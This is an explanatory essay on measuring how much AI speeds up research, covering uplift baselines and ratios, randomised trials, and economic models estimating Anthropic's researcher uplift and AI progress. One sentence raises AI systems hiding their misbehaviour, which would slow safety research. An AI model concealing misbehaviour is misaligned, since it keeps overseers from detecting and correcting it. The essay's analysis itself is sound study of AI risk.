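# AI speed-ups to research: how they are measured and whether they are a safety risk

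## What uplift means and why some developers treat it as a hazard

Uplift is the difference between what a person or group can do with AI and what they can do without it. Most buyers of AI want as much uplift as possible. In June 2026, however, the AI developer Anthropic limited what its new model, Claude Fable 5, would do for people building the most advanced AI systems, because it considered speeding up their work a risk. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when the limits applied. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers were angry and that the company apologized a day after the release.

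Anthropic's case rests on the claims that AI makes researchers meaningfully faster and that faster research in some fields is dangerous. Arguments about either claim tend to go wrong early because people use "uplift" to mean different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several contradictory definitions. RAND, a policy research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, uses the term for the help bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison.

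### The baseline and the user

Every uplift figure compares results with the AI under study to a baseline without it. In a hypothetical test, for example, participants plan a difficult laboratory procedure and experts score the plans out of 100.

| Who | Baseline | Score at baseline | Score with the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Nothing | 5 | 60 | 12 |
| Novice | The internet | 20 | 60 | 3 |
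| Novice | An older model | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Novice | An expert's advice | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| Specialist | The internet | 75 | 90 | 1.2 |
| Well-funded team | The internet | 90 | 99 | 1.1 |

The novice ends at 60 in every row, but her uplift is twelvefold or nil depending only on what she had before. No row is the "true" one. The internet baseline suits the question of what language models have changed since they appeared. A company deciding whether to release a new model while its old one is still on sale has reason to prefer the older-model baseline, but that baseline can hide cumulative uplift. If three releases in a row each multiply the novice's score by 1.5, her score ends at about 3.4 times its starting value, though no single release looks alarming.

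Specialists and teams seem to gain little because they had little room to gain, but the order reverses when gains are measured by the proportional drop in failures. Compared with the internet, the model halves the novice's failures (from 80 to 40) and cuts the team's by 90% (from 10 to 1). If the scores were the chances of getting each step of a project right, and the project had 20 independent steps that all had to work, the team's chance of finishing would rise from about 12% to about 82%, while the novice's would stay near zero.

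Developers therefore need to specify both the baseline and the user in their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would trigger extra precautions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework whose threshold is "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. The user is someone with no expertise in the subject for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and someone with roughly undergraduate knowledge for cyberattacks.

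Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, use the term harmful capability uplift for the added ability to cause harm that a user gains from a model beyond what existing tools already give. They measure it as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of the person with AI}}{\text{performance of the person alone}}$$

The person "alone" still has a search engine and ordinary documentation. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. If the person alone scores zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a new harmful act possible. They also ask for a third test condition, the AI with no person, so that researchers can tell real collaboration from a person copying out the model's answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices given several language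 models for difficult biology problems often scored lower than the models did alone. The novices were not getting all the help the models could give, so a measurement of their uplift could understate what a more skilful user would gain.

A ratio also has a ceiling, which matters when someone uses it to set a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, and those with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53, a little below its threshold of 2.8 for stricter protections, but applied the protections anyway. Since nobody can score above 100%, the ratio in that trial could never have passed 4. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest uplift of safety concern, which this trial could not have detected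 however good the model was. A high score also doesn't mean that a participant could have produced a working weapon, since every participant with Claude still made critical errors.

### Time, output, value and pace

"How much faster AI makes research" can refer to at least four quantities, though people often quote a single figure for it. Economic models link these quantities with formulas, but they are not interchangeable.

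*Task speed-up* measures how much faster someone completes a single task. An AI researcher who used to spend eight hours writing the code for an experiment and now spends two has a task speed-up of four.

The amount she produces will probably not quadruple, since she also reads, attends meetings and waits for results. It could also rise for reasons unrelated to time saved. She may now ask for charts and small tools she would never have bothered to build by hand, and a count of finished items would include them.

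If a researcher was already choosing her experiments sensibly, the extra ones AI lets her run are those she used to rank too low to run, so the value of her work grows less than its quantity. *Researcher uplift* is meant to express that value in units of speed. It is how many times faster she would have to work without AI to produce work of the same value as she now produces with it. A hundred extra charts that she could easily do without would hardly change it.

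The last kind of speed-up is the *overall research speed-up*, which is how much faster a whole field or company progresses. Progress in AI needs computing power as well as people. If all experiments have to wait for the same chips, faster coding mostly makes the wait longer.

Anthropic has reported very different results for staff productivity and for the pace of its AI progress. In February 2026 it surveyed 16 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6, and they estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice as productive. Four months later, with a more capable model in use, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results published with Fable 5, reported no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress that it could attribute to AI. Both can be true, because the staff were estimating their own productivity, not how quickly the models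 improve.

### Two routes to harm

One danger is that AI enables someone to cause a particular harm they couldn't have caused without it. Anthropic sets separate thresholds for different users. One covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The other covers models that would let a well-resourced team develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. In June 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted for vetted partners. It treated the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons, but judged that it fell short of the threshold for new ones, though much less clearly than earlier models had. Anthropic thought the model could likely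 speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success, which would be dangerous if those teams intended harm.

The other danger is that a field advances faster than its safeguards, even if nobody intends harm. Anthropic worried in February that its work might help other developers build equally risky systems faster "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", and it gave the same reason for the limits on Fable 5.

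*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways faster research could create risk. First, AI may speed up some kinds of research more than others, so that offensive capabilities arrive before the defences against them. Safety research may also gain less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Second, even if AI speeds up all research equally, legislatures, regulators and workers learning new trades may keep their old pace. If AI doubled the speed of all technical research, offensive and defensive alike, discoveries would come in the same order as before, but legislatures and regulators would have half as long to respond to each.

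Whether this increases risk is much less settled than whether a novice should have help with a bioweapon. Anthropic itself wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Its reasons for thinking that risk might not rise included the lead that democracies now hold over authoritarian states. Chan and colleagues add that useful defences, such as AI forecasting of attacks, could prove easier to automate.

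The two dangers require different evidence. To test whether a model helps novices plan an attack, researchers can give novices a task that resembles the harmful one and let only some of them use the model. The weakness of this method is that the substitute may not resemble the real task closely enough, and nobody can ethically run the real one. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to show that results on a safe stand-in predict results on similar tasks before anyone relies on the stand-in.

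Even a well-run trial of that kind cannot show that a field is advancing faster than its safeguards. That would require knowing the pace of the field, the pace of its safety work, and some idea of what both would have been without AI, and there is no second AI industry to serve as a comparison. Proof that engineers write code twice as fast with AI would supply one of these inputs and leave most of the others unknown.

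### Kinds of evidence and how to read them

Economic models are used to estimate how a given speed-up on tasks should change the pace of a field, which is the quantity that matters most for the second danger, but the estimates depend on assumptions. Randomised trials can show that AI caused a change, but they usually involve a few dozen or a few hundred people on tasks of limited length. Surveys of laboratory staff are quick and cover real work, but respondents have to imagine doing that work without AI. Work records, such as the amount of code merged or the hours spent on each activity, show what happened but not why. Occasionally a company lets outsiders inspect all of this. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for models, are the most plentiful evidence, but Chan and colleagues note that they mainly cover software engineering and that nobody knows how directly a score translates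 into productivity in a real workplace.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. Perhaps the keenest engineers took up AI first and would have written more code anyway. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those outside it. Tasks can differ because people give AI the jobs it does well and keep the others. Anthropic's February survey may show the effect. The company deliberately included staff from general research and infrastructure roles, and their estimates were lower than those in its earlier surveys of heavy users.

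*Randomisation* is the usual remedy. Researchers decide by chance who gets the AI, so talent and enthusiasm are spread about equally between the groups, and more evenly the larger the groups are. That leaves the AI and luck as the explanations for any difference in results. The trial can still go wrong if participants without access secretly use AI, or if the developer updates the model halfway through. Even a sound trial tests only particular people doing particular tasks with a particular model, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against reading a single study as evidence about AI in general.

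Researchers report a *confidence interval* to show how much chance could have affected a result. If they repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true figure. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. An interval entirely above 1, like this one, is good evidence of a benefit. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect and with every other value inside it. The interval accounts only for chance, so a selection effect or a badly chosen task can make the result wrong even when the interval is narrow.

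A finding of no effect needs careful interpretation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. Access to language models did not improve novices' results on the *primary endpoint*, the one main outcome that researchers name in advance so that they cannot pick whichever result looks best afterwards. But few people in either group succeeded, so the result is weak evidence of how much the models could help. Novices with the models did do better at one component, growing cells, which took them less time and fewer attempts.

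Methodologists disagree about how strong the evidence should be, partly because they disagree about which mistake is worse. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers who claim a new effect to accept only a 1-in-200 chance of reporting one where none exists. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a 1-in-20 chance. They are more concerned about overlooking a dangerous model, and want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. A large enough trial could meet both standards, but of the nine public evaluations of harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate, four give no sample size, and only one of the other five had more than 25 participants or teams in each condition.

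## From faster tasks to faster research: the economic models

Suppose an AI researcher spends half her working time writing code and half on everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. She then gets an AI tool that makes her coding ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 55, five for the code and 50 for the rest, so she gets through projects about 1.8 times as fast. A tool that produced the code instantly would only bring her to 2. If AI speeds up a share $\beta$ of the work by a factor $g$ and leaves the rest alone, the speed-up of the whole is

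$$\frac{1}{(1-\beta)+\beta/g}$$

which can never exceed $1/(1-\beta)$. For someone who codes for a quarter of her time, that ceiling is 1.33.

The ceiling assumes that every project needs the same mix of code and other work as before, but the mix can change. When code is quick to write, she might test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week working out which one to test. Her output can then more than double even though she thinks no faster. How far it can rise depends on how well extra code can substitute for extra thinking. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a *production function*, a formula for calculating output from the quantities of inputs.

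### From lines of code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which assesses risks from advanced AI, used production functions to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic from one published figure. According to *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic's engineers were each producing 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa initially assumed that each new line of code was worth as much as an old one.

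His simplest model uses the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $q_n$ is the quantity of code, $q_o$ is the quantity of everything else the researcher does, and $\beta$ is the share of her time she spent coding before AI. For simplicity, each quantity is measured relative to its level before AI, so they all start at 1. If she did everything three times as fast, both inputs would triple and so would $Y$. The ratio of her output with AI to her output without it can therefore serve as her researcher uplift.

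Kwa then assumed, pessimistically, that AI helps with nothing except code. Under Cobb-Douglas, the best way to divide her time doesn't change when coding gets faster, so $q_o$ stays at 1 while code rises by a factor $M$. The uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, her output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83. An eightfold rise in code is three doublings, and each doubling multiplies her output by only about 1.41.

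The uplift depends heavily on $\beta$. It is 2 if coding took up a third of researchers' time before AI, and 4 if it took up two-thirds. Kwa chose a half because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, but he said he was substantially uncertain about it.

### When code is a better or worse substitute for other work

Cobb-Douglas also builds in an assumption about how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written $\sigma$. At zero, the two kinds of work are like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra wheels are useless without extra frames. At high values they are nearly interchangeable. Cobb-Douglas fixes $\sigma$ at 1, and nobody knows whether that is right for AI research. Kwa therefore repeated the estimate with a more general function in which $\sigma$ can take other values:

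$$Y = \left[\beta\, q_n^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\, q_o^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Suppose AI multiplies the code she writes per hour by $g$, and she divides her time so as to get the most research done. The share of her time that goes to coding is then

$$s = \frac{\beta g^{\sigma-1}}{\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)}$$

If $\sigma$ is above 1, faster coding draws her into doing more of it. If $\sigma$ is below 1, she soon has all the code she can use and moves her time to the work that is holding her up. Her code output changes with both her speed and her hours, so $M = g \times s/\beta$. Putting her chosen division of time back into the production function gives her uplift, and the two results fit together:

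$$U = \left[\beta g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Kwa could observe neither $g$ nor $\sigma$. But since $M$ is 8, each guess at $\sigma$ leaves only one possible value of $g$, and so only one value of $U$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, he got these results:

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Researcher uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Implied coding speed-up per hour |
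|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.56 | 3.5% | about 114 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 17% | 23.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 32% | 12.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.83 | 50% | 8.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 70% | 5.7 |
| 2.0 | 2.91 | 83% | 4.8 |
| 3.0 | 3.07 | 95% | 4.2 |

The implied coding speed-up varies by a factor of nearly 30, but the uplift hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute, researchers have cut their coding hours, so only an enormous speed-up can explain eight times as much code, and that speed-up frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they have nearly doubled their coding hours, and a speed-up of about 4 is enough to explain the same increase in code.

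They come out so close partly by luck. For values of $\sigma$ near 1, the change in the estimate is approximately

$$\Delta \ln U \approx \beta(1-\beta)\left[-\ln M + \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln M)^2\right](\sigma-1)$$

Raising $\sigma$ has two opposing effects in the bracket. A smaller speed-up can account for the same amount of code, which lowers the estimate. Any given speed-up also becomes more valuable, because researchers can move more of their time to the faster work, and this raises the estimate. The effects cancel when $\ln M = 2$, or $M = e^2 \approx 7.39$, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 8.

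If code output had risen 30-fold, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from about 3.5 to 8.5, so the estimate will become less stable if output keeps climbing. The coincidence also doesn't extend to estimates based on the speed of coding instead of the amount of code. An hourly speed-up of 8 implies an uplift of 2.2 if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 4.5 if it is 2. Kwa therefore prefers to measure output rather than speed. Output already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time, which gives some indication of how much they valued more code.

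The eightfold rise is also evidence against the ceiling of 2. If $\sigma$ were zero, researchers could use only as much code as their other work could absorb, and code output could at most have doubled. So either code can partly replace other work, or much of the new code was not worth writing. Kwa thinks $\sigma$ is at least 0.5, since a lower value would mean that Anthropic's contributors now spend less than 17% of their time coding. Anthropic could check this using time records. If the share of time spent coding is about the same as before AI, $\sigma$ is close to 1.

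### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably speeds up coding a throwaway chart more than coding a large experiment, where mistakes matter more. In another version of the model, Kwa split code into low-stakes and high-stakes code, assumed the two substitute poorly for each other ($\sigma = 0.5$), and set the speed-up on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code.

If researchers split their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code before AI, an eightfold rise in total code implies that they now write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. About three-quarters of the lines they now write are low-stakes. The total value of the code rises by a factor of about 6.2 instead of 8, and the uplift is the square root of that, 2.49. Kwa considered it plausible that low-stakes code took up between 30% and 90% of coding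 time before AI. The uplift is 2.66 at 30% and 2.33 at 90%.

All of these figures assume that, after allowing for the split between high and low stakes, a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. But AI may simply use more lines to do the same job. Kwa used a rough estimate, based on ten developers in an earlier METR trial, that code written with AI has 1.83 times as many lines. That would cut the true increase in code from a factor of 8 to about 4.4, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also be writing code because they enjoy working with AI, or code that they barely need, and in that case how they use their time is a poor guide to what the code is worth. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any help with non-coding work. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, the basic figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

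Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5. This was his own opinion, and others at METR disagreed. He noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other human had. Nate Rush, one of those who disagreed, found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single metric. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half the code has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The Cobb-Douglas model then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

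Rush's objection seems stronger than any objection to the choice of production function. Changing $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 2 changes the estimate by about 6%, while allowing for plausible doubts about the code itself can lower it from well above 2 to well below 2. The estimate is best read as a conversion rate from useful code to researcher uplift, which can be applied only if someone can supply a trustworthy count of that code.

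### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has done much of the work connecting researcher uplift, which he calls labour acceleration, to the pace of AI progress. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a labour acceleration of $Y$ as AI help that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run $Y$ times faster. Under this definition, the company can spend as much on running the AI as on salaries.

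Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) describes a fourfold acceleration as one where a company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up in exchange for technical staff who did four hours of work every hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard.

Similar questions about AI speed-ups can have very different answers. Having four times as many employees speeds up research much less than having the same employees work four times as fast, because a larger team has to coordinate. Asking people how long their current work would take without AI overstates the speed-up, because they have switched to tasks that AI does well. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt guessed that this work might take 3 to 20 times as long without AI, while he put the actual engineering speed-up at the leading companies at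 about 1.6 times.

The definition is hard to apply to work that people would never have done by hand. A reader pointed out that companies train reasoning models partly on data that other AI models generate or grade. Without AI for this, staff working at double speed might not be able to build such a model at all. Greenblatt replied that he meant to count only the kinds of work that employees would otherwise do or typically do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise.

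Researchers also need computing power, or *compute*, to run their experiments. In the interviews reported in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit on how much faster progress could go if AI supplied abundant research labour. One said that there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Greenblatt's rough formula for the pace of algorithmic research, the search for better ways to build and train models, is therefore another Cobb-Douglas function:

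$$R = L^{0.55}\, C^{0.45}$$

$L$ is researcher uplift and $C$ is the increase in compute for experiments. If both double, research goes twice as fast. If compute stays the same, a fourfold uplift makes research about 2.15 times as fast, and doubling the pace of research requires an uplift of $2^{1/0.55}$, or about 3.5. Kwa applied this formula to his own result and found that an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast.

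Better algorithms are not the only source of AI progress, however. Companies also improve their models by training them with more compute, and faster researchers don't create more chips. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs, so the overall pace is

$$P = \tfrac{2}{3}R + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

$P$ reaches 2 only when $R$ reaches 2.5, which takes an uplift of about 5.3. An uplift of 3.5 doubles the pace of algorithmic research but makes overall AI progress only about 1.67 times as fast. Kwa compared the 3.5 with the point at which Anthropic would report a doubling, but Anthropic's statement was about the overall pace of its progress. By Greenblatt's own calculation, 5.3 is the better comparison. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 corresponds to overall progress about 1.5 times as fast.

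Greenblatt acknowledged that the exponents are guesses. He thought 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute were somewhat plausible, as were the reverse values. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 3.7 if the labour exponent is 0.7, and about 21 if it is 0.3. He understood that the model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies a required uplift of about 8.

Anthropic estimated, in a passage Greenblatt quotes, that doubling the pace of overall progress would need roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. It had just reported a fourfold gain based on a staff survey, so this would mean an uplift of around 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical, perhaps because under his formula an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast. The exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, lower than anything he had suggested, for the result to be no more than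 a doubling. Anthropic may have meant only that its survey figure would have to reach 40, without claiming that the survey measures researcher uplift.

### How the same doubling can require an uplift of ten

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the previous year as over the year before that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used this finding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to estimate the uplift AI was giving Anthropic's researchers. She calculated that the uplift must be about 10 if AI caused the acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain.

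Cotra began by separating algorithms from training compute, as Greenblatt had. If only algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace when they normally account for two-thirds of progress, and about 3 times as fast when they account for half. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it were both uncertain, she widened the range to between 2 and 3.

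Next, she assumed that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so both exponents are 0.5. The uplift then has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic research, which is between 4 and 9.

Up to this point the calculation closely resembles Greenblatt's, and his 5.3 is inside the range. The larger difference comes from Cotra's last step, which allows for ideas getting harder to find. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives the standard economic model of this. If $A$ is the quality of algorithms and $E$ is the effort that goes into improving them, then, with $\theta$ for how quickly ideas get harder to find,

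$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\theta} E^{\lambda}, \qquad\text{so the growth rate of } A \text{ is proportional to } \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\theta}}$$

As algorithms get better, $A^{\theta}$ grows, and the same effort yields slower improvement. Companies have kept up the pace by adding researchers and compute every year.

Leaving compute aside, suppose a company had to double its research labour every year to keep its algorithms improving at a steady rate, and did so by hiring. AI then doubles that rate. The company now uses up two years' worth of discoveries in one year, so by the end of the year it needs four times the labour it had at the start to sustain the new rate. Hiring still only doubles its labour, so AI has to supply the other factor of two, on top of the uplift that first doubled the rate.

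Greenblatt explicitly left out these diminishing returns because he was estimating the effect of an uplift at a given moment, whereas Cotra was estimating the uplift a company would need after several months of faster progress. The table compares her figures, which use an exponent of 0.5, with the two that follow from his exponent of 0.55.

| | Double the pace of algorithmic research | Double the pace of all AI progress | Keep all AI progress at double pace for several months |
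|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up needed in algorithmic research | 2 | 2.5 | 2 to 3 |
| Exponent on labour | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Uplift needed at first | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4 to 9 |
| Allowance for harder ideas | none | none | raises the figure to about 10 |

Counting training compute separately raises the requirement from 3.5 to 5.3. Changing the exponent from 0.55 to 0.5, with algorithms still supplying two-thirds of progress, raises it to 6.25. The remaining increase to 10 comes from harder ideas and the possibility that algorithms supply a smaller share of progress.

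So someone who believes in an uplift of 5 and someone who believes in 10 may agree on how research works. An uplift that jumped to 5.3 and stayed there would double the pace of progress for a while, but the pace would then gradually fall back towards its old level as the easier discoveries ran out. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* relies on the same mechanism, and faster growth in the number and quality of researchers is one of the two things that drive its results. Neither calculation shows whether AI's own improvement would raise the uplift quickly enough to keep progress accelerating.

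### What the models take for granted

These shares and exponents are guesses or simplifying assumptions, not experimental results. Kwa arrived at half of working time by asking people what seemed reasonable, Greenblatt offered 0.55 as his best guess, and Cotra gave labour and compute equal weight to keep the model simple. The arithmetic that follows is sound, but the answer can be no more certain than these inputs.

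Using Cobb-Douglas for labour and compute is a bigger assumption than any of the exponents, because it implies that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. With Greenblatt's weights but an elasticity of 2, an uplift of about 4.2 would double overall progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, no uplift would be enough. Even infinitely fast researchers would make algorithmic research only 2.2 times as fast and overall progress 1.8 times as fast, because compute would still limit their experiments. Kwa could mostly ignore the elasticity between code and other work because he knew how much code output had risen, but there is no comparable public figure for labour and compute.

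Greenblatt thinks Cobb-Douglas is about right for increases of less than about 30-fold. The interviews with researchers point towards a lower elasticity, since they describe a backlog of experiments, which a shortage of compute would produce. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* goes further and treats experiment compute as the only input, partly to simplify the model, so researcher uplift has no effect in it.

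One argument against a compute bottleneck starts from the fact that companies had far less compute a few years ago. If compute was already the bottleneck then, hiring more researchers should have achieved almost nothing, which is hard to believe. If it was not, the growth in compute since should have made labour the scarcer input. The usual reply is that experiments have grown as models have, so a company now needs much more compute to run the same number of useful experiments.

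Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using two versions of the production function and data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Four companies over eleven years provide at most 44 annual observations, nearly all from a time when people did almost all the research, so they are a weak basis for predicting what happens when AI supplies most of the labour.

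Working backwards from a measured acceleration, as Cotra did, also assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than usual. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Using Greenblatt's exponents, he found that accounting for faster compute growth brought AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic below half. If experiment compute had doubled beyond its normal growth, the uplift needed to double overall progress would fall from 5.3 to about 3.

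Economists who have tried to model the whole feedback loop from better AI to faster AI research are no more confident. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models this loop and lists data that AI companies could release to improve its parameter estimates. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, two of the paper's nine co-authors called their own estimates "very loose" and wrote that the most uncertain link is how much an increase in AI capabilities speeds up algorithmic progress.

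## Cheaper work and newly possible work

All the estimates of researcher uplift above depend on how long people would have needed to produce work of the same value without AI. This time can be sensibly estimated only if they could have produced such work without AI at all.

Work is *cheaper* if the person could have done it before by spending more time or money. It is *newly possible* if they could not have done it with any amount of time or money they could realistically have spent. Suppose a historian who can't program uses AI to build a searchable database of old shipping records. This is new for her but not for the world, because programmers have built such databases for decades. For a professional programmer, the same database would only be cheaper. A proof of a conjecture that nobody had proved before is new for the world.

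The word "realistically" is somewhat open to interpretation. The historian could have hired a programmer or spent two years learning to program. Whether AI made her database possible, or only cheaper and faster to build, depends on how much money and time she had.

### Why time saved can overstate value

Speed is an especially poor measure of work that people would not have done without AI. Imagine a researcher who works 40 hours a week, with each task earning points for how much it advances her research. An analysis takes her 10 hours and earns 10 points. An interactive chart would take her 20 hours and earn 2, so she never makes one.

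AI then cuts the time for an analysis to 8 hours and for a chart to 1 hour. An hour spent on charts now yields 2 points and an hour spent on analysis yields 1.25, so she makes all eight charts she can use and spends the rest of the week on analyses.

| | Her week before AI | Her week with AI | The same output as with AI, made by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 4, in 40 hours | 4, in 32 hours | 40 hours |
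| Charts | none | 8, in 8 hours | 160 hours |
| Total time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 200 hours |
| Total value | 40 points | 56 points | 56 points |

If asked how long this week's work would have taken without AI, she can truthfully say 200 hours, a speed-up of 5. But her work is only 1.4 times as valuable as before. The four analyses she used to do in a week would now take 32 hours, a speed-up of 1.25.

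METR (2026) calls these three quantities uplift on new tasks (5 in the example), uplift in value (1.4) and uplift on old tasks (1.25). *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that uplift in value lies between the other two if people divide their time as well as possible and doubling all their work would double its value. People don't always divide their time well, and METR warns that the order could reverse if they misjudge where AI helps them.

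The gap between time saved and value gained can be very large. If each chart would have taken 200 hours by hand instead of 20, her uplift on new tasks would be 41, and the value of her week would still have risen by a factor of 1.4. Tom Cunningham calls work like her charts "Cadillac tasks", low-value extras that people take on only because AI has made them quick to do. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. He thinks such code might be 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code.

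*Formal Uplift* gives the example of one of its two authors, who started making apps for his own use when a version of Claude could produce a working one from a single request. An app that would once have taken him months now took minutes. Cunningham and Whitfill think it would be a mistake to conclude that his productivity had soared, because he had made almost no such apps before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him.

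The same reasoning limits what a chart can be worth to the researcher in the example. If it had been worth more than 20 points, she would have made it by hand, since 20 hours of analysis gave her only 20. If it were worth less than 1.25 points, she wouldn't make it now. So an observer who knew the hours could place its value between 1.25 and 20 points without asking her.

There is no such upper limit for work that was out of reach. The fact that the historian didn't build a database before AI doesn't show how much she wanted one. Her time "without AI" is either infinite or a guess about how long she would have taken to learn programming, so a speed-up calculated from it means very little. Cadillac tasks and newly possible work can look identical in a record of what people did before and after they got AI, because in both cases people go from doing none of the work to doing some. But Cadillac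 tasks nearly always have modest value, whereas newly possible work could be worth almost nothing or a great deal.

Substitution of this kind also affects estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work, measured by wages, and that it made the tasks they gave it about five times as fast. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives the 17%. METR objects that the work categories are broad. Someone who writes memos at work may ask Claude for more of the kinds it writes quickly, while the memos she used to write get hardly any faster. With enough switching of this sort, Claude could greatly speed up the tasks people give it and still add almost no value.

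### Cases from software, mathematics and biology

Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes caused many of Bun's crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of those mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved all 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and at least two others checked each piece of code for faults before it went in. Bun already had a large test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so Sumner could check that the new version behaved like the old one. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according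 to figures from Sumner that Willison (2026) quotes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and didn't have to pay.

Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to port Bun from Zig to Rust by hand, which makes the 11-day port about 33 times as fast in calendar time. But he wrote that a year without fixes or new features was not a realistic option. He had planned instead to keep the Zig code and impose stricter rules for managing memory. The port's value to Bun is therefore whatever the Rust version is worth beyond that plan, which the 33-fold speed-up doesn't measure.

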